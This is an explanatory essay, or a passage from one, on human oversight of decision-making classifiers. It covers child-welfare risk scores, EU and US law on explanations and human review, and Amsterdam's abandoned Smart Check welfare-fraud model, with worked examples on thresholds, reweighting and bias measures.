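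Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of real meetings about 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the scores. Those teams were supposed to discuss each report before looking at its score, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend.

When the score matched the team's judgment, the caseworkers noted this and moved on. The researchers never saw them question such a score. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a very high or low score conflicted with their judgment, they discussed it longer, but usually to explain why the model had got it wrong. Only two decisions changed, after scores of 16 and 20, and both times the team decided to look further into a report it had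 planned to close. Across all the reports, scores and decisions were not significantly linked.

Some of the caseworkers' objections were valid. The model used only past records, so it had no information about the current report. The caseworkers knew, for example, that a child had just been hurt in a fight with their mother, or that a family was already seeing a social worker. In one case they thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight.

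Other objections were mistaken. Caseworkers often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, but the model didn't use criminal records. Some admitted that they hadn't read the training material. Caseworkers had information that the model lacked and could overrule it, but they had only a vague idea of what its score already included, which makes it hard to combine the score properly with their own information. Someone who wrongly believes a score includes a parent's conviction may leave the conviction out of their own judgment, or lower the score to allow for it.

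Eiermann and colleagues can't say how often the caseworkers were right to disagree, since the transcripts don't show what happened to the children. The study also covers just one county, soon after it began using the model, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a larger trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors received a risk score for randomly selected cases. With the score, more of the children at highest risk received services or went into foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Little changed for children at lower risk. The trial found no sign that the score widened racial disparities.

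In both counties, people acted mainly on high scores, but they did so far more in Northampton. The supervisors there were deciding which cases needed a closer look, while the Douglas County teams had reached a view before they saw the score. It may be easier to use a score to direct attention than to change one's mind because of it. But asking people for their own view first is also one of the better-supported ways to stop them from accepting bad advice, so whichever comes first, people may still accept bad scores or ignore good ones. The Northampton trial shows that a model can improve people's decisions, but not that people correct the model's errors.

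### Reviewing decisions or inspecting the model

Nearly all of this evidence is about people who judge one case at a time. A person who inspects the whole model has a different task and seems to have a better chance of catching errors. In the apartment experiments, for example, the researchers could easily see from the weight of $350,000 per bathroom which apartments the model would misprice. But when they showed the same weight to hundreds of participants, who looked at one apartment after another, those participants were more likely to go along with the model's mistake than people who couldn't see the weight.

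Many faults are nearly invisible in a single case. Doctors questioned the asthma rule when they read it, but an asthmatic patient with a low predicted risk would have looked much like any other low-risk patient. Discrimination is even harder to see in a single case because it is a difference between groups. A manager who prefers a German applicant to an Italian one can usually find another reason in their files. The doctors who reviewed the health algorithm's scores corrected little of its racial bias, which researchers found by comparing thousands of patients.

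Correcting the model also takes less work than reviewing its decisions. Suppose a fault leads a lender's classifier to wrongly approve 200 of 10,000 applicants. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors must check all 10,000 files and still misses 80 errors. Someone who finds the fault in the model can prevent all 200 with one change, as long as it doesn't cause new errors.

The evidence therefore favours inspecting the whole model for recurring faults, but it is uneven. The evidence against relying on reviews of single decisions comes largely from controlled experiments, while support for whole-model inspection comes mostly from individual successes, and people rarely publish inspections that found nothing. None of these experiments compared the number of faults found by people given the model with the number found by people given its decisions. Inspection also requires either a model small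 enough to read or the means to run it on many cases. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who used heatmaps to judge whole networks rated faulty ones only a little lower than sound ones.

Reviewers of single cases are still the only people who can use a fact that isn't in the data, such as an injury reported that morning. They can concentrate on such facts if the organization tells them exactly what the model has already counted. Their reasons for overruling the model also help whoever inspects it. If fifty caseworkers say that a score reflects the wrong parent, the problem is probably a feature that the designers should fix, not just one child's score.

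## What does the law require of explanation and human oversight?

If a classifier rejects a loan application without human involvement, EU law lets the applicant ask for an explanation and usually for a human review. US federal law entitles the applicant to a short list of reasons but not to a review. Both sets of rules mostly deal with individual decisions, although many of the worst faults in classifiers show up only across many decisions.

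### Decisions made without a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes them, or when the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

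The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a lender could have a clerk sign every refusal and argue that a person had decided. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses this in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The EDPS considers a decision automated in effect if the clerk accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and wants organizations to treat it that way. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it to decide whether to offer a contract.

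### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic, but the agency replied that the logic was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent CK a score indicating very good credit, which contradicted the result that led to the refusal.

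A court in Vienna asked an expert what a proper explanation would contain. The expert's list included the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after, so that CK could check the answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can contest the decision. The explanation must make clear which of their personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a company's system doesn't excuse it from this duty.

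So a lender with a neural network couldn't comply by handing over the weights. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does. This would help someone whose payment record contains a mistake, but it wouldn't show them that their address acts as a proxy for nationality.

The phrase "actually applied" may cause problems for lenders that use feature attributions, because attributions can misrepresent the classifier. The judgment doesn't discuss such methods, so it leaves open how accurate an attribution has to be.

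The Court of Justice ruled that a company concerned that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court rejected this rule because EU law requires the competing interests to be weighed in each case.

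### What an overseer must be able to do

The GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision. The EU's AI Act also regulates the system itself, if it counts as high-risk. Under Article 14, a provider must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
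- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

Article 26 adds that the organization using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this requires a readable model. A provider could probably satisfy Article 14 with a neural network if it provided good documentation of where the network fails and gave the overseer suitable tools. Awareness of a risk is also weak protection by itself. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who had heard that a system might lead them to discriminate still discriminated.

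If an organization used a high-risk system in making a decision about someone, Article 86 lets that person demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, this right covers cases in which a person made the final choice. It doesn't apply to systems for critical infrastructure, or where other EU law already provides the same right.

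Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 to delay them. For stand-alone uses such as credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For systems built into products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider that has lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without new obligations as long as the design stays the same.

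The date when Article 86 takes effect is less clear. Cuatrecasas says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the delayed part. Until a court or the legislature settles this, the GDPR gives a refused applicant a more certain legal basis.

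The amendment also makes it easier to look for proxies, which requires data on traits such as ethnicity. The GDPR restricts the use of such data. A new Article 4a allows organizations to use it to detect or correct bias, but doesn't require them to look for proxies. The use must be strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymized data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the organization must delete the restricted data afterwards.

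### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give specific reasons when they deny credit, so a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders have 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the decision.

*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains how this applies to scoring systems. The reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. It has to list "age of automobile" if that was a reason, even if its connection to repaying a loan is unclear. The number of reasons isn't fixed, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against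 the applicant. For example, a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

To pick the reasons, a lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and list the factors on which the applicant did worst. The commentary accepts two averages: that of all applicants, or that of applicants who only just passed. The choice can change the answer. Take the toy lender's weights of 0.8 for missed payments and −0.3 for years at the address. With made-up averages, the calculation for its usual applicant looks like this:

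| | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 3 | 2 |
| Average of those who just passed | 0.5 | 3 |
| Extra log-odds compared with them | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Average of all applicants | 1 | 9 |
| Extra log-odds compared with them | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The applicant's main problem is missed payments if the lender compares them with the average for applicants who barely passed, but a short time at their address if it uses the average for all applicants. Either answer complies with the law, and with only two factors the lender would probably list both. With twenty factors and room for four, the choice of average can decide which ones the applicant hears about.

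Both methods require each factor to have its own score, as in a point score or a GAM without pairwise terms. A neural network has no such scores, so a lender has to construct them with a feature attribution, which may leave out the factor most worth correcting. The CFPB allows other methods whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it is hard to see how a lender could show this similarity for a model in which the factors interact.

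If a person and a classifier both take part in a lending decision, the reasons given for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. When an applicant passes the classifier's scoring but a loan officer then refuses the loan, the notice has to list what the officer looked at.

In 2022 the bureau published a circular on these duties for lenders that use complex algorithms, but withdrew it on 12 May 2025 along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give reasons still applies because it comes from the regulation. A larger change took effect on 21 July 2026, when the bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Under that test, a neutral-looking rule could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. A refused applicant therefore still learns that the district counted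 against them, but can no longer use the regulation to challenge the district as a proxy based on its results alone.

Some states go further. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers. They will also have to show a refused customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct mistakes in it. This would help a customer find a clerical error that was not included in the four reasons.

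### Checking the model instead of the decision

US bank regulators also have guidance on examining whole models. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing a version from 2011. It describes "effective challenge", in which experts critically examine a model from its development onward. These experts need enough knowledge to judge the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

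To validate a model, reviewers examine its design and the choice of data, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. For models whose theory is hard to assess, the guidance mentions interpretability measures or comparison with other models as more practical options. It also warns that an accurate model can carry a high risk if a bank misuses it. The pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as protective was likewise accurate but risky if misused.

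The same principles apply to models from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. This approach is much closer to what the evidence supports than having a clerk check files one by one. But the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators can't act against a bank just for ignoring it. They can act only if poor handling of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

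The guidance covers ordinary classifiers but not generative or agentic AI. In November the OCC published a separate framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the current administration's term for AI. It covers credit decisions, among other uses. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no new expectations for banks. It allows a bank to classify a system's risk partly by the degree of human oversight.

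### Green's case against human oversight rules

That last idea presumably means that a system with a human reviewer counts as less risky. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that this is a mistake. He surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict only fully automated decisions, some direct officials to use their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them rely on oversight that research suggests people mostly can't provide reliably.

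Worse, in Green's view, the rules make bad systems acceptable. An agency can defend an otherwise indefensible, error-prone risk score by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The vendor and the agency then avoid responsibility, while officials take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a system in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions, but doesn't want to ban algorithms or remove the official. If the system violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the task or can't be trusted, the agency shouldn't use it, even with a reviewer. If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency must produce evidence that this oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency must then publish the justification and get democratic approval before using the system.

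Officials in Rotterdam defended their welfare model for years, which shows why someone other than the agency should check. The evidence on oversight is harder to provide because the best of it comes from trials with real cases, such as the one in Northampton County. An agency would therefore need permission to try a system before it could justify using it. Green's claim about people's abilities also looks slightly too strong now, since supervisors in that trial made better decisions with the score, though not necessarily by catching its errors.

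### What makes oversight fail

The EDPS, itself an EU regulator, has raised similar doubts. In its 2025 paper, it lists common assumptions that it considers wrong, including that operators have the authority to decide, that people and machines work better together, and that explanations improve oversight. In one study it cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They made significantly worse choices when a computer's recommendation was wrong and came with an easily understood explanation.

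Several of its examples have little to do with how well anyone understood the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different amounts of help. Advisers could override it, but they had too many clients and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments, staff were supposed to check debt notices before they went out. But their targets were based on the number of notices, so many went out without a proper check.

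The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a way to intervene, the information needed to judge the output, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. Article 14 of the AI Act deals mainly with the first two, and Article 26 with authority. Neither article would stop a manager from setting a target like Robodebt's. Unlike Green, the EDPS still treats real-time human oversight as a central safeguard, though only one of several.

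*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consider overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop. This is plausible for a bank that makes thousands of credit decisions a day. A named executive who is accountable for the classifier has a reason to have the whole model examined, while a clerk can only review individual decisions.

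### The case for keeping a human reviewer

Some arguments for a human reviewer don't depend on catching the classifier's errors. Green lists several before criticizing the rules. An algorithm applies fixed logic and can't adapt to a case its designers didn't expect. Many people also believe that a government decision should respond to the individual's circumstances, and some find it dehumanizing to be evaluated only by a machine. A reviewer who really listens could therefore be worth having even if they rarely change the outcome.

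Reviewing the decisions that people contest also has a practical advantage, because those decisions are probably wrong more often than others. The GDPR's right to human intervention works this way, and the person who requests the review can add facts that the classifier never had. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of all applicants, but only 60% of the refusals that people contest are correct. To improve accuracy, a reviewer of every file would again have to overrule wrong decisions at more than 19 times the rate of correct ones, while a reviewer of only the contested refusals would need a rate just over 1.5 times as high.

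CK's complaint is the kind of case where this should work. Anyone with the authority to look at the file could have asked why a customer with a very good credit score was refused a €10-a-month phone contract. But CK had to go through an authority and several courts just to learn how the agency had reached its result, and most people won't do that over a phone contract. Nobody contests a wrong approval either, so a lender that reviewed only complaints would miss those mistakes.

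## What happened when Amsterdam built a readable and audited classifier?

Amsterdam tried nearly all the usual safeguards at once on a welfare classifier called Smart Check. The city chose a readable model with few features, asked welfare recipients for advice, tested for bias, left the decisions to people and let outsiders audit the results. By its own estimate, it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city abandoned the project in November 2023, after a live pilot.

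### What the city wanted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, says in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

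The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first check. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* lists the goals in the city's internal documents: investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than the caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city mainly hoped to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess.

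The model was an EBM, which adds up one readable curve per feature. It used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. None was an applicant's gender, nationality or ethnic background, and the designers also tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

A flag alone did not lead to a refusal. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, in another department, made the decision. The city also planned training and written instructions to keep staff from trusting the model too much.

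### Advice from welfare recipients

In late 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other citizens. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, objected to the lack of democratic control, and found the use of personal data out of proportion to the few irregularities it would uncover. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

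The team removed age and some other features, then continued the project. The council had influenced which features the model used but not the city's decision to build it.

### Training data from past investigations

The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether a case had been worth investigating, and the city admitted that this was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had judged one group more harshly, the model could learn the same bias.

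More than half of the training cases had the label "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data gives scores that are too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose that half of the training cases are positive, that only 7% of real applicants are, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. The odds behind a score of 0.56 then have to shrink accordingly:

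0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096

Odds of 0.096 correspond to a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This is a rough estimate, because the caseworkers' 7% includes mistaken flags and leaves out cases they missed. But anyone who compared the two percentages could have seen the problem before the pilot.

### The first model's errors

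The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were right. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
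| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. These rates imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating, and when base rates differ like this, the two error measures conflict.

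The city decided to equalize the last row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials wanted each group to bear the same amount of harm from needless investigations. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency and neglected the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

Wrongly flagging the same share of each group is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't protect innocent people in each group equally. If the city had reduced the wrongly flagged share of non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, their false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 25.9% for Dutch applicants. Both groups would have had the same number of wrong flags per 100 applicants, but the non-Dutch group had fewer innocent people per 100.

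By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

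### How reweighting works

The team then retrained the model with reweighting, which Alcarva also tested on loan applications. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula for how much each training case counts:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both

The top of the fraction is the share of cases that would have both if group and label were unrelated. Here is how it works for 100 made-up investigations:

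| Nationality and label | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 25 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 15 | 20 | 1.33 |
| Western, worth investigating | 25 | 30 | 1.20 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 35 | 30 | 0.86 |

In the weighted data, half of each group is worth investigating, so a feature no longer helps to predict the label just by revealing nationality. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the same four kinds of case in the same directions. It used nationality only to set the weights, and the model still did not use it as a feature.

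A single case can gain a lot of influence this way if its group is small. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ten candidates for promotion in a fire department. Three of the candidates are Hispanic, and the only one of those three who was promoted gets a weight of 1.8.

The formula balances the labels, but this does not guarantee balanced errors. Ionescu and colleagues tested it on 3,000 rounds of simulated data with accurate labels. When a minority group really had more positive cases, reweighting narrowed the gap in false negative rates between the groups, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority. A logistic regression's false negative rate for the minority rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, while overall accuracy hardly changed. With a decision tree, reweighting widened the gap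 from almost zero to 4.3 percentage points.

In Amsterdam, a missed case could be someone who receives too much money and later has to repay it, an outcome the city was trying to prevent. But if past investigators had been too hard on migrants, the same weights might have corrected the bias in the labels. The simulation is also an imperfect guide because its models received the group as a feature, and Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effects may differ for models that don't.

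Amsterdam's reweighting seemed to work on the older applications. The new model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% better than the caseworkers at picking applications to investigate. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is a slight overstatement because a more accurate model could have narrowed both gaps.

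### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 (accounts differ on the exact months), the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations went up, and the applications the model flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, as the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

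The city's own account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable. It reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model, which a fair comparison would require. I find the reporters' version more convincing because they published the counts behind it, although those counts also came from the city.

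Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months or so to test and improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November because the city could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The city council later agreed.

### Why did the bias reverse?

Investigations probably rose because the threshold was too low for real applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. Nobody has established why the bias changed direction.

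Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but it can't fully explain the pilot's results. On the older applications, the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, while in the pilot it wrongly flagged women more often. Something other than the weights must have changed between the two tests, perhaps the applicants or the way staff judged them. The pilot's pattern also matches the one the city had found among its caseworkers. That may be a coincidence, but staff decided which of the model's flags were wrong, so their habits could have affected the count.

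Chance could account for some of the gap in wrong flags between men and women. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 82 men and 100 women, the count for women would be 22% higher. But a gap at least this large would occur about 16% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. With three times as many wrong flags in each group, the same 22% gap would be very unlikely to be chance. So a percentage without the counts is weak evidence of bias, and a pilot of this size may be too small to show that a model is fair.

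### An audit run on the city's computers

The city gave reporters the code, several versions of the model and its documents, but data protection law prevented it from sharing real applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the reporters wrote the tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals.

The reporters got confusion matrices for the model before and after reweighting, on the training data, the older applications and the pilot. The matrices covered eight ways of dividing applicants by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. The reporters used them to find that the first model had been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that reweighting for nationality made the difference larger. The city had missed this problem, and later confirmed that its bias analysis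 had not looked at children.

The reporters had to trust the city to run the tests honestly. They saw no sign that it had changed any numbers, and the results largely matched its internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its split between training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain.

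Totals also limit later analysis, because separate matrices for women and for non-Dutch applicants don't show how the model treated non-Dutch women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting might make the model fair to migrants on average while it still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

### Which safeguard found which fault?

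| Fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Age counted as a sign of fraud | The Participation Council objected to the list of features |
| The first model wrongly flagged more migrants and men | The city compared errors by group on older applications |
| Caseworkers wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals | The city ran the same comparison on its staff |
| The model caused more investigations, and its bias reversed | The live pilot |
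| The model wrongly flagged more parents | The reporters' audit |

None of these discoveries came from reading the model's curves. The short list of features helped because it let people with no technical training object to the use of age, but a neural network with the same 15 inputs would have allowed that too. The designers may have used the curves to correct odd patterns during development, though no such corrections appear in the published accounts.

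The curves did not reveal the faults that ended the project. A curve can show that having several addresses raises an applicant's score, but not which groups have several addresses or how many innocent people in each group score above 0.56. Checking that requires the outcomes and the applicants' nationality and gender, and the designers had deliberately left nationality and gender out of the model. The curves also could not show whether investigators had labelled the training cases fairly, or who would apply for welfare in the summer of 2023.

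The employees who checked flagged applications supplied the verdicts that the bias tests needed, a use of human review the city may not have intended. But they judged files individually, and the difference between men and women appeared only when somebody added up the verdicts.

### Should the city have tried at all?

Bodaar told the reporters the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Groot Wassink said a pilot with a heavily biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, was less comfortable with stopping, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Amsterdam had promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by the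 time the reporters published their story.

Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated but still opposed the model. She wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and its own distrust of people on welfare. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. She thinks that whether a city should profile its residents is a political question that can't be settled with a checklist.

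De Zwart thought that Smart Check carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Amnesty International goes further and wants governments to ban risk-profiling algorithms, as Van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International*. Van Trigt also notes that there is little evidence that such algorithms work. Smart Check's pilot adds none, but its threshold was badly chosen, so it is a poor test of what a better model could achieve. A better model would still not satisfy De Zwart, who doubts that a government may use people's past behaviour to judge what they will do.

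He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it. This algorithm could also be biased and overlook some groups more than others, but people it flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.
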